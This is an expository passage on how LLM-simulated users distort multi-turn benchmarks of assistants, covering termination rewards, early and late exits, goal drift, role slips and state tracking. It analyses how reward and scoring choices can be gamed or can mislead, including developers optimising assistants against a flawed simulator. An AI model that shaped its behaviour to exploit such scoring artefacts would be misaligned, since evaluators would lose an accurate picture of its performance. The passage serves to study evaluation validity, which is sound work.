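A model trained this way learns when people leave, whatever their reason. Naous and colleagues note that people typically leave without telling the assistant how it did. The data therefore mixes users who got what they wanted with users who gave up. This is more realistic than a prompt that lets the simulated user leave only when satisfied, but the trained model's end token doesn't show that the assistant succeeded.

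Gul and colleagues began UserLM-2.0 with the same kind of training, leaving out conversations with only one user message. At this stage the model ended 62.5% of its test conversations. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own conversations and receives a score for each. It held eight conversations for each of 10,000 goals, and the training algorithm strengthened the behaviour in those that scored above the average for their goal. The score was:

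```
reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

termination = +0.2  if the user ends after conveying all subgoals
              −0.2  if the user ends before that
               0    if the user never ends the conversation
```

Quality is 0 if the conversation has a basic fault, such as a user message repeated word for word, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of subgoals conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a classifier judges that a real person wrote the messages, and 0 otherwise. For a goal with four subgoals, when quality and naturalness are both 1, the rewards are as follows.

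| What the simulated user does | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conveys all four subgoals, then ends | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| Conveys all four, never ends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Conveys three, never ends | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Conveys three, then ends | 0.75 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.55 |

A simulated user that stops too early incurs the penalty and also loses the chance to raise its coverage. Staying too long lowers the score by only 0.2, but that can still decide a comparison, because the algorithm compares conversations about the same goal and many of them will differ in little else.

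Gul and colleagues trained another version without the termination reward to find out what it contributed. That version ended only 32.6% of its conversations, compared with 82.8% for the full model and 62.5% for the model before reinforcement learning. Without the termination reward, reinforcement learning had therefore made the model worse at ending conversations, probably because the coverage reward favours saying more and nothing in the remaining score favours stopping. This version did convey slightly more of its subgoals than the full model, 90.4% against 88.0%.

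These percentages include early endings, so they don't prove that the full model stops at the right time. The results are more informative for goals with a single subgoal, where UserLM-2.0 ended 98% of conversations and conveyed the subgoal in 99%, so at least 97% had both a stated request and an ending. With seven subgoals, it ended 66% of conversations and conveyed 79% of the subgoals on average, so a substantial number of conversations could have ended too early.

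The reward also depends on a fairly inaccurate grader. During training, Qwen3.5-9B counted the subgoals that the user had conveyed. Compared with labels from a stronger model, its count was off by 0.77 subgoals on average. An error of one subgoal can turn the bonus for a well-timed ending into a penalty. The reward had a large effect despite this noise, which suggests that a more accurate grader could improve stopping further.

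A more basic limitation is that the reward depends only on the simulated user's messages, because the grader isn't shown the assistant's replies. The simulated user therefore still gets its bonus for ending the conversation after a wrong answer, as long as it had asked for everything.

Olivia Gonzalez, who lost her booking when the stop string ended the conversation, would have earned the 0.2 bonus for her badly timed exit because she had already conveyed her whole request. The reward works better for ordinary chat, where the assistant can usually deal with a request in its next reply. Gul and colleagues point out that they trained and tested UserLM-2.0 only on chatbot conversations, with no database or other environment. To train a simulated user for bookings, a developer would probably need to make the bonus depend on something the assistant has done.

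### Counting, dropping or repeating the affected runs

An evaluator who finds early stops in the results has to decide how to handle them, and the obvious choices all have drawbacks. Suppose a tested model would succeed in 70 of 100 tasks if the simulated user always stopped at the right time, but early stops occur in 7 of those 70 tasks and 12 of the other 30. The higher rate in the second group is plausible because difficult tasks tend to take longer and involve more conditions that the simulated user can miss.

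| Treatment of the 19 stopped runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No early stops (the correct result) | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Count them as failures | 63 / 100 | 63% |
| Drop them | 63 / 81 | 77.8% |

Counting the stopped runs as failures lowers the tested model's score because of the simulated user's mistakes. Dropping them causes a slightly larger error here by making the score too high, because the model would have failed most of those runs.

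Let p be the true success rate, a the share of would-be successes that end early, and b the share of would-be failures that do.

```
count as failures:   p(1 − a)
drop:                p(1 − a) / [ p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b) ]
```

Dropping the stopped runs gives the correct answer only if a = b, or if p is 0 or 1. In the example, a is 10% and b is 40%. An evaluator usually can't check whether a and b are equal, because that would require knowing how the stopped runs would have turned out.

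Dropping stopped runs can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model would succeed in 75 of 100 tasks, but 7 of those runs and 2 of the other 25 stop too early. This model is better than the first, and it still leads by 68% to 63% if the evaluator counts stopped runs as failures. If the evaluator drops them, the second model scores 68 out of 91, or 74.7%, and falls behind the first model's 77.8%.

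The third option is to repeat the affected runs, as Lee and colleagues do. This keeps every task in the score, including the difficult ones. In the example, it would restore the correct 70% if each task always had the same outcome, but outcomes often vary between runs of one task. Suppose the tested model would pass a task half the time, and early stops affect 10% of the runs that would pass and 40% of those that would fail. If the evaluator repeats the task until a run has no early stop, the model passes with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

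The validator that identifies bad runs can introduce a similar bias. When Lee and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen conversations by hand, they found that it had wrongly rejected 10% and missed a deviation in 9%. The wrong rejections may affect the tested model's results, although Lee and colleagues say they only cause a repeat. The validator can see the answer key, and one of the paper's examples is a simulated user who asks about "hypertension" in general when the key requires specific diagnosis codes. A tested model is more likely to fail after such a vague question. If the validator rejects these conversations and the controller repeats them, the average score should go up, even though a user might naturally ask that question.

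Most of the deviations the validator missed were small, such as a user leaving without asking for the final double-check. Lee and colleagues judged that none was serious enough to invalidate a task.

If repeating the runs isn't possible, the evaluator can at least report a range. In the first example, 63 runs succeeded and 19 stopped early, so the correct score is between 63%, if all 19 would have failed, and 82%, if all would have succeeded. When the ranges of two models overlap, early stops alone could account for the difference between their scores.

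### A penalty for asking questions

Early stops also distort comparisons when one model holds longer conversations than another. Suppose two models would each succeed in 80% of tasks if the simulated user never left early. The first needs four turns on average, and the second needs ten because it asks more questions before it acts. At each turn, the simulated user has a 5% chance of leaving too early, which makes the task fail. For simplicity, assume that every conversation has the average length.

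```
four turns:  0.80 × 0.95⁴   =  0.80 × 0.815  =  65%
ten turns:   0.80 × 0.95¹⁰  =  0.80 × 0.599  =  48%
```

Two equally good models score 17 percentage points apart. Even a model that never made a mistake would score only 60% over ten turns, less than the four-turn model's 65%. A developer who used this benchmark to improve an assistant would learn to make it ask fewer questions and perhaps skip confirmations, which could easily make it worse for real customers.

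A constant 5% is a simplification. A simulated user is probably more likely to leave after a reply that sounds final, such as a summary of a booking, than after a direct question. If so, the penalty would fall mostly on assistants that summarise and confirm, and less on those that ask many questions.

The data from Lee and colleagues fit this pattern but don't establish it. For the tested model o4-mini, runs with more user turns succeeded less often, even among runs of the same task. Wrong exits that the validator missed could contribute to this, but conversations may also get longer because the tested model is already doing badly. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need to know how often the simulated user wrongly ended the conversation at each turn.

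Measures of consistency such as pass^k, which requires all k runs to succeed, magnify the effect. If the simulated user ruins 5% of runs at random, a tested model that makes no mistakes scores 95% on single runs but 66% (0.95⁸) on pass^8. A reader could easily mistake this drop for unreliability in the tested model.

In the hospital benchmark's main result, o4-mini succeeded at least once in five runs on 96.5% of the simpler tasks, but in all five on only 57.7%. Lee and colleagues set the temperature of the tested models to zero, so they attribute the variation between runs to the simulated user's wording. They inspected failed conversations and mostly found real mistakes by the tested models, such as forgetting an earlier condition when the user phrased a follow-up differently. The gap is therefore probably mostly due to the tested models' mistakes rather than the simulated user's, though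 readers couldn't tell this from the score alone.

### When the simulated user stays too long

The effect of a late stop depends on what the simulated user does with the extra turns. If the two models only exchange thanks, as in the conversation with James Kovacs about a bookshelf, the database doesn't change, so a controller that checks it at the turn cap will give the same result as if the user had stopped on time. But a controller that counts every capped run as a failure will record some successes as failures. Under that rule, with a limit of six messages, 78% of the conversations in the test by Gul and colleagues would have counted as failures because DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't leave.

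New requests do more damage. Teja and colleagues tried a prompt in which the simulated user kept a list of the options it had tried and those that remained, but didn't record whether the last attempt had succeeded. In 252 of 500 runs, the simulated user booked a taxi and then asked for the other car models on the list. It carried out its instructions correctly in only 35.0% of runs, compared with 72.6% for a plain prompt without the list.

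In an ordinary evaluation, this would lower the tested model's score. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with an answer key, so an assistant that does what the customer says will fail if the key contains one taxi and the customer has asked for three, even though the database was correct two requests earlier. A controller could reveal such cases by saving a copy of the database after every turn. If the database matched the answer key and later stopped matching it, someone should check whether a late request was the cause.

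Some measures can't detect late requests at all. Suppose a workflow requires 11 tool calls, and the conversation produces those 11 correctly, followed by three that nobody needed. Teja and colleagues define three measures that treat this run very differently:

- Survival rate is the share of the expected calls completed before the first error. It gives 11/11, or 100%.
- Tool accuracy divides the number of correct choices of tool by the expected or the actual number of calls, whichever is larger. It gives 11/14, or 79%.
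- Goal success requires exactly the expected calls and no others, so the run fails.

A simulated user that stops too late can also raise the assistant's score. Naous and colleagues had UserLM-8b and two prompted models play users who needed help with 65 coding and mathematics problems. The assistant succeeded if any of its attempted solutions was correct. Under this rule, an extra turn could not lower the score, and it might give the assistant another chance to get the answer right.

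Naous and colleagues set the probability of UserLM-8b's end token to zero for these conversations, so the results don't show how the model's stopping behaviour, which was the best in their PRISM test, would have affected the assistant's score.

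## How conversation history affects the simulated user

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the controller sends the simulated user its goal and the whole conversation each time it has to write a message. The simulated user has to judge its progress from that text. It can often slip out of its role and behave like an assistant, or depart from its goal (goal drift). Either problem changes the tested model's task in a way that the final score doesn't show.

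### Swapped roles in the transcript

According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the most common simulated user in work on training assistants is a language model instructed to role-play. The instructions include what the person wants and lines such as "You are role-playing as a human USER".

The conversation can reach the model in two forms. Teja and colleagues paste it into the prompt as plain text and ask for the next user message. The other form uses the chat format, in which each message has a label that marks it as the user's or the assistant's. Chat models have learned to write the next assistant message, so to get a customer's message out of one, the controller swaps the labels. The prompts that Zheng and colleagues print for their trained simulators work this way. Yusuf Rossi's conversation about the keyboard would look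 like this to the two models:

| Message | Label for the tested model | Label for the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Rossi asks about exchanges | User | Assistant |
| The shop's assistant asks for an email address | Assistant | User |
| Rossi offers a name and zip code | User | Assistant |

The model playing Rossi therefore writes in the assistant role, where it was trained to give helpful answers. When the tested model asks a question, the transcript with swapped roles looks like a user asking an assistant for help, and only the role-play instruction indicates otherwise.

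### Slipping back into the assistant's role

Naous and colleagues tested how easily this happens. Each of their 2,000 conversations began with the user asking a multiple-choice question, such as the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved, with "beast" among the options. GPT-4o then wrote a reply in which the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. The simulated user wrote the next message and failed if that message contained one or two of the options, which the researchers counted as an attempt to answer.

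A second test measured whether the simulated user kept to its request. This time the user asked an open question, such as who sang "I'm a Nut". The assistant couldn't answer and offered something else, such as information about unusual musical instruments. The simulated user passed if it turned the offer down and stuck to its question. GPT-4o graded the results.

| Simulated user | Stayed in the user's role | Kept to its question |
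|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini (prompted) | 80% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B (prompted) | 63% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (prompted) | 78% | 55% |
| UserLM-8b (trained on users' messages) | 94% | 95% |
| USP-8b (trained on users' messages) | 98% | 98% |

GPT-4o was the strongest assistant in the table but the worst at staying in the user's role. Naous and colleagues argue that the two roles require opposite habits, since a user should be stubborn about what they want and an assistant should adapt.

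The first test is somewhat harsh. A person who has just been asked for the answer might write "is it beast?", which the test would count as a failure. The researchers had no results from people to compare with, so it's unclear how far below a normal rate 39% is. But the same rule applied to every model, and the gap between GPT-4o and the trained models is too large for an occasional guess to explain. The slips came in the user's second message, so they can happen even in a short conversation.

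A simulated user that answers its own question does part of the tested assistant's job, and one that accepts whatever the assistant offers can make it fail. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, describe a simulated customer who accepts a refund in store credit although the customer's goal rules this out. Under τ-bench's scoring, the assistant would get a zero for issuing the credit, even though the customer agreed to it.

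There is also evidence that the slip gets worse as a conversation continues. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted the average assistant activations from the average user activations to get a direction that separates the two roles. Pushing the model's activations toward the user side made it write shorter, more casual requests, even with no instruction to play a user, while pushing them the other way made its requests long and structured.

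In 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, with the assistant's side taken from recordings, the model's activations pointed less far in the user's direction as the turns accumulated. Describing the user in more detail didn't prevent this. With a demographic profile, the activations pointed slightly further in that direction on average, but the decline was steeper.

This is better evidence about the simulated user's wording than about its decisions. In a separate set of 3,150 simulated conversations, the same measure had a correlation of 0.52 with how closely the simulated user matched a real person's writing style, but only 0.20 with how closely it matched the person's way of interacting with the assistant. A falling value probably means that the messages sound increasingly like an assistant's. It is less certain that the simulated user also becomes more compliant.

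Pushing the activations towards the user's role throughout a conversation isn't a good remedy. In maths tutoring, real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages and made a mistake in 10%. The simulated student's rates were already slightly higher, at 39% and 13%, and a strong push raised them to 57% and 25%. The push also made simulated students with different profiles harder to tell apart.

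### Losing track of the goal

A simulated user can stay in character and still stop following its instructions. Mehri and colleagues read about 50 conversations in which two small models played the user and sorted the failures they found.

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing parts of the goal | 33% | Returns both items when it should return one and exchange the other |
| Contradicting the goal | 23% | Invents credit card details that the goal says the user doesn't have |
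| Ending wrongly | 21% | Leaves before a reply arrives, or never leaves |
| Running out of turns | 12% | Reaches the limit before booking all the flights |
| Wrong priorities | 11% | Keeps pursuing something impossible and neglects the rest |

They also divided each goal into parts and had a language model check each part after every turn. Across five prompted models and three sets of tasks, the simulated users failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts. Some types of part failed far more often than others. In τ-bench's retail tasks, Llama 3.3 70B completed or properly attempted 99.6% of what it was asked to do but followed only 46.1% of the rules about how to behave, such as being a private person who reveals little.

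Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a single lapse marks a behavioural rule as broken for the rest of the conversation, while the simulated user has until the end to attempt a task. The checks on these rules were also less reliable, matching human annotators in 73% of cases compared with 91% for tasks. Still, the gap is large, and it is what one would expect from a model trained to be helpful, which finds it easier to ask for things than to hold information back.

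### Stateless and stateful simulation

Zheng and colleagues call a simulated user *stateless* if it writes its next message directly from the goal and the conversation. A *stateful* one first updates an explicit record of its progress and then writes. In the notation used earlier, with Sₜ for the record and Φ for the step that updates it:

```
stateless:   uₜ  ~  p_user( · | G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ )

stateful:    Sₜ  =  Φ( Sₜ₋₁, G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ )
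             uₜ  ~  p_user( · | Sₜ, G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ )
```

The record draws only on the goal and the conversation, but it helps because the model no longer has to reconstruct its progress while also writing a message. However, each record is built from the previous one, so a wrong entry can persist.

Mehri and colleagues built User Goal State Tracking (UGST), which gives the simulated user an updated status for each part of its goal before every message. The status can be complete, incomplete or attempted, where "attempted" means that the user did what it could but something else prevented success. These updates raised the average success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points, but on the hardest set of goals, Gemma 3 27B's success rate fell from 83.0% to 73.9%.

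Training small models to reason about their own progress before each message was more successful. On the same goals, Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 61.3% to 75.4%. After training, it needed only the goal and the conversation as input, so a simulated user can track its progress without a separate tracker.

### When the assistant's replies serve as the user's memory

The 500 long travel bookings that Teja and colleagues constructed are a much harder test of memory, because later steps often depend on how earlier ones turned out. In one printed goal, the taxi from the station has to come exactly one hour after the train's booked time. If every train is full, a long-distance taxi replaces the train, and the station taxi has to come two hours after the long-distance taxi's booked time.

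The simulated user, Qwen3 235B, had the same plain prompt and goals throughout. The researchers changed only how the assistant worded its replies, and the share of workflows the simulated user carried out correctly varied by 30 percentage points. The last column gives the results with ReUST (Reasoning + User State Tracking), the researchers' method for making the simulated user keep a record.

| Assistant's style | What it reports after each attempt | Plain prompt | ReUST |
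|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-only | Which task succeeded or failed | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Terse | Success or failure | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| History | Every value tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| Suggestive | The details of the attempt, plus alternatives after a failure | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Echo | The details of the attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |

In one conversation, the goal lists five car models to try in order when booking a taxi. With the tool-only assistant, the simulated user gives up after three and moves on to the restaurant. With the echo assistant, which repeats the car model it has just tried, the simulated user gets to the fourth, and the booking succeeds. Of the workflows that failed with the tool-only assistant, 82.8% passed with the echo assistant.

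The simulated user named each car model in its own earlier messages, which are still in the conversation. The echo assistant only repeats these details in the latest message, next to the result. The plain-prompt failures therefore come mostly from poor use of the history, not missing information. More repetition doesn't always help, since listing every value tried so far worked less well than repeating the latest one.

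This is a serious problem for comparing assistants because the tested model's style changes how well the simulated user works. The assistant in these experiments chose the right tool in 99.98% of cases and the right details in 99.67%. Yet a benchmark that required the prescribed sequence of bookings and counted every failure against the assistant would have scored it at 62.8% in one style and 92.8% in another. ReUST scores the same two styles at 96.0% and 94.2%, which nearly closes the gap and reverses the order.

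Some of the echo assistant's advantage might be deserved, because a person making a complicated booking would also benefit from hearing what the assistant has just tried. But the 30 points measure how much help this simulated user needs. A developer who optimised an assistant against that user could end up with one that repeats everything to customers who remember what they asked for.

The effect may be smaller in ordinary benchmarks. Teja and colleagues used unusually long goals, counted a single skipped step as failure, and compared the five styles using only one simulated user. Their advice to test a simulated user against several styles of assistant still seems sensible, since it requires no human participants.

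### What the record has to contain

ReUST changes only the prompt. Before each message, the simulated user writes a structured note that the assistant never receives. The table shows the main entries from two consecutive notes in one of the printed examples, before and after a request for the 6:00 train.

| Entry | Before the request | After it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Last outcome | Hotel booked from Tuesday | No train at 6:00 |
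| Fixed details | London Victoria to Cambridge, five people, Tuesday | The same |
| Tried | None | 6:00 |
| Remaining | 6:00, 7:00, 8:00, 9:00 | 7:00, 8:00, 9:00 |
| Next action | Ask for the 6:00 train | Ask for the 7:00 train |

Teja and colleagues compared this with simpler prompts, all with Qwen3 235B and the terse assistant.

| Prompt | Workflows carried out correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.6% |
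| Full goal repeated at every turn | 64.2% |
| Free-text summary of outcomes, with current task and next action | 80.0% |
| Lists of tried and remaining options, without the last outcome | 35.0% |
| ReUST | 93.2% |

The 35.0% comes from the prompt described earlier. With that prompt, the simulated user often kept asking for taxis after it had booked one, probably because a list of remaining options looks like a list of things to do.

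The paper describes the difference between this prompt and ReUST as reasoning over the tracked state. But ReUST also adds the last outcome and the next action to the note, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the two extra entries. The free-text summary, which also records outcomes, beat the plain prompt by only 7.4 points. The simulated user seems to need both the outcomes and the exact list of options.

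Repeating the goal made things worse here, whereas Mehri and colleagues, whose goals were much shorter, found that it helped. A 900-word reminder that doesn't show what has already happened could easily make a model return to an earlier step, although neither study tested this explanation.

Most of ReUST's gains came from bookings that depend on an earlier result. Averaged over four simulated users, the share of restaurant bookings with the right details rose from 82.9% to 92.4%, while the shares for hotels and trains, already close to 100%, didn't change. Success still fell as workflows got longer, about as steeply as with the plain prompt.

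The method also needs a capable model. DeepSeek V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, improved from 84.6% to 97.4%, but the much smaller Qwen3 32B fell from 25.2% to 16.8%. The smaller model gave the right details more often, but its requests also led more often to the wrong kind of booking or to too many bookings. Keeping the note may have been another task it couldn't do reliably. Evaluators who use a small model as the simulated user to save money should therefore check that keeping a note helps it.

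### An agenda that the model can't rewrite freely

In ReUST, the language model maintains the record itself, writing out the whole record again at every turn. ARGUS, built by Zheng and colleagues, keeps the record in an ordinary program, and the model can change it only through four operations. This record is a modern version of the agenda that simulated users had in 2007.

Before the conversation, GPT-5.1 turns the written goal into a user profile and a list of tasks, each with its requirements and any conditions. Rossi's goal becomes one task, which covers both the keyboard and the thermostat. Its one condition is that Rossi accepts a keyboard with no backlight if the assistant reports that no keyboard matches everything Rossi wants. The program puts the tasks on a stack with the first one on top.

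At each turn, a first call to the language model updates the stack and a second writes the message. Suppose Rossi has just said which items to exchange, and the assistant replies that the preferred keyboard is out of stock and asks whether Rossi would like one with no backlight or a white backlight. Under ARGUS's rules, the update would go roughly as follows.

```
stack before:   1. say which items to exchange            (sub-task)
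                2. exchange keyboard and thermostat       (main task)

POP       Rossi has already named the items, so 1 comes off.
MODIFY    The out-of-stock condition applies, so the main task is now
          to accept a keyboard with no backlight and keep the thermostat.
PUSH      The assistant has asked a question, so answering it goes on top.

stack after:    1. choose the keyboard with no backlight  (sub-task)
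                2. exchange keyboard (no backlight is
                   acceptable) and thermostat             (main task)
```

The second call receives the whole stack but focuses on the top item, so Rossi chooses the keyboard with no backlight. The fourth operation, *wait*, leaves the stack unchanged. It would apply if the assistant had only written that it was still checking the stock.

A sub-task comes off the task list as soon as the user has done its part, but a main task stays until the assistant confirms in the past tense that it has finished the task, so "I'll exchange both items now" isn't enough. The simulated user may send the stop string only when no tasks are left or the assistant hands the customer to a human agent. It must also mention all the unfinished parts of a task together. If the model follows these rules, they should prevent the failure of the thermostat exchange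 seen in the original τ-bench run.

The program can't guarantee that the model does this, because the model still decides when a condition applies and when a task is finished, and nothing checks those decisions during the conversation. If the model issues a malformed operation, the program ignores it and doesn't ask for another.

### How well ARGUS's users behave

Zheng and colleagues score behaviour with 12 yes-or-no criteria in four groups: sticking to the facts, obeying the user's rules, pursuing the goal and using the right format. A conversation passes a group only if it meets all of that group's criteria. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates, so one weak group lowers it sharply. For example, pass rates of 95%, 95%, 95% and 35% give 66.5%, compared with an ordinary average of 80%. A Qwen3 235B model does the grading and is also the model being tested.

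| Simulated user in the shop tasks | Plain prompt | UGST | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3% | 65.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.7% | 63.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73.1% | 63.1% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.1% | 74.7% | 85.6% |

UGST is stateful too, but it did worse than a plain prompt with the two larger Qwen models. Keeping a record isn't enough if the model rewrites it in free text and introduces errors. UGST's simulated users invented facts in 25.2% of the shop conversations, the highest rate of any method, compared with 11.5% for ARGUS. ARGUS improved most on forbidden behaviour, such as revealing information too early or accepting an offer that the goal rules out. Its users did something forbidden in 21.7% of conversations, compared with 39.3% to 46.6% for the other methods. ARGUS was only slightly better than the rest at following if-then instructions.

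The stack accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave a plainly prompted Qwen3 30B the same structured goal and similar behavioural rules, but no stack, its score in the shop rose from 65.1% to 78.0%. ARGUS, which includes the stack, reached 85.6% with the same model. So well over half of the improvement came from a clearer goal and better instructions, which any evaluator could adopt without building a stack.

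ARGUS's advantage was also small or absent on a set of tourist-information and booking tasks, where the plain prompt already did well. With Qwen3 235B, ARGUS's simulated user costs about 1.2 cents per conversation, five times as much as with the plain prompt. Training an 8B model to use the stack cut this to about a tenth of a cent, and that model scored 85.8% in the shop.

### Successes that the user made easier

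A tested model can pass a task even though the simulated user broke its instructions. Zheng and colleagues call this a false positive and calculate its share of all successes:

```
                          successes with at least one violation by the user
false-positive rate  =  ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────

all successes
```

The simulated user had broken a rule in 33.6% of the reported successes with ARGUS and in 48.1% to 60.6% of those with the other methods. For most of the other methods, the share was at least half.

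In one example, the user wants a room in the centre of town. If there are several options, the user should ask for the expensive ones, and if several remain, the assistant should pick the one with the lowest total price. The assistant finds two hotels in the expensive category, the Gonville Hotel at £147 and the University Arms at £237, and the simulated user picks the Gonville straight away because it is cheaper. In another example, the search returns ten trains. The user should ask for departures after 5:28 and then for the earliest arrival, but names the 5:29 train immediately. Both bookings match the answer key, so both runs count as successes.

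In these conversations, the simulated user did some of the tested model's work, so the model didn't have to compare prices or repeat a search. But these steps were easy, and many real customers would have done them too. The false-positive rate counts this help the same as serious violations, such as inventing an order number, so it shouldn't be read as the share of successes the tested model didn't deserve.

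The rate also can't show whether violations raise scores. If violations had no effect on success, the rate would equal the share of all conversations with a violation, and a better-behaved simulated user would still lower it. The success rates are better evidence, but they are mixed. In the shop, the tested model succeeded more often with ARGUS than with the plain prompt, whichever of six models played the user. In the airline tasks, it succeeded less often with ARGUS for four of the six, although the simulated users behaved better. Misbehaving users seem to make some tasks easier and others harder, so an evaluator can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

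Even people find some of the violations hard to judge. Five of the researchers labelled a shared set of conversations, and their agreement was 0.86 across all 12 criteria but only 0.46 on whether the simulated user had followed its if-then instructions (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Both examples above involve if-then instructions.

Zheng and colleagues suggest testing assistants only on conversations in which the simulated user met every criterion. This would remove the shortcuts, but the remaining conversations may be easier than average, which is also a problem with dropping runs that stopped early. The distortion might be modest with ARGUS, whose behaviour score was 84.9% on the easiest quarter of the shop tasks and 80.2% on the hardest. It could be larger with UGST, whose score fell from 68.7% to 55.4%.

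## How conversation history affects the tested model and comparisons between models

The tested model also receives the whole conversation each time it replies, and much of that text is its own earlier messages, so a wrong guess in its second reply becomes part of its input for every later reply. This can make a model do worse in conversation than when it receives the same task in a single message. Comparing models is also harder, because two models that start with the same goal soon have different conversations.

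### Wrong guesses that stay in the conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much worse models perform when an instruction arrives in pieces. It splits 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into short messages. In one maths problem, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting arrives will probably give three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

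GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece of the instruction to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user had revealed every piece. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than with the full instruction in one message. When the models got all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Errors in the simulation don't explain much either, since a manual check found that they put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of conversations.

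A further condition shows that the conversation history itself lowers scores. After the last piece, the user sent one more message that listed all the pieces again. GPT-4o averaged 76.6% on four tasks in this condition, compared with 90.9% when it got the same list with no earlier conversation.

Laban and colleagues think the main problem is that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on those assumptions. On code and maths, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first tried in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since problems that invite early answers may also be harder. But the explanation also fits the finding that even the correct programs models wrote in conversation were 27% longer than those they wrote from a full instruction.

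The researchers ran every instruction ten times and split the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, so they conclude that models lose more reliability than ability. The definitions partly explain this result, because four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and on those a model could drop from ten passes to two on an instruction and still have an aptitude of 100.

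### Errors that lead to more errors

Testing whether a model's mistakes cause further mistakes requires changing the mistakes while keeping everything else the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a very simple task. The model gets a dictionary that gives a whole number for each of a set of common words. Each turn, the model receives a word and adds its number to a running total. The researchers count a turn as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so an earlier error isn't counted again.

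If a model got each turn right with a constant probability p and never recovered from an error, its chance of a perfect run of t turns would be pᵗ. The number of turns after which this chance falls to s is:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

With a constant per-turn accuracy of p = 0.99, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after about 69 turns. Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its share of perfect runs fell below one half within 15 turns. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% to produce that, so the model's accuracy must have fallen over the course of the runs.

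The longer input alone could have caused this. To check, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models stayed nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

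Qwen3 models that reason before answering ("thinking" models) didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Laban and colleagues, however, found that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the adding task, the model has all the information it needs and can work out the total without its earlier answers, and the Qwen3 models' reasoning didn't refer back to them. When a request is only half specified, a model can reason carefully and still guess wrong about what the user wants. Replies from o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were also 33% longer, which left more room for assumptions.

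Deleting older turns from the input reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning. This works when the task is to keep a running total, but a booking assistant would lose the customer's first requirements.

### What has changed in newer models

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested more recent models with a simulated user who, like real users, may also change a detail given earlier or finish one task and move to a related one. The last message always completes the original benchmark task, so the original answer key still applies. The table gives GPT 5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happens twice per conversation.

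| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Web-style search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Reveals details gradually | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Changes details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Switches task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Does all three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Gradual disclosure now lowers maths scores by only three percentage points. In the 2025 study, it lowered GPT-4.1's score from 91.7% to 70.7% on problems from the same collection. The newer test spreads the details over fewer messages, but Laban and colleagues found a large rise in unreliability with as few as two messages, so much of the improvement is probably real. The 39% figure is therefore a poor guide to what current models lose on simple problems. The small loss on maths does not extend to search,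 or to switching tasks, where the model has to keep some of the earlier conversation and disregard the rest.

The samples are small. Each of the 50 software tasks counts for two percentage points, so GPT 5.5's apparent gain when the user changes details is only two tasks. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on software when the user did all three things, but it tended to use up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so the zero reflects that limit as well as the conversation history.

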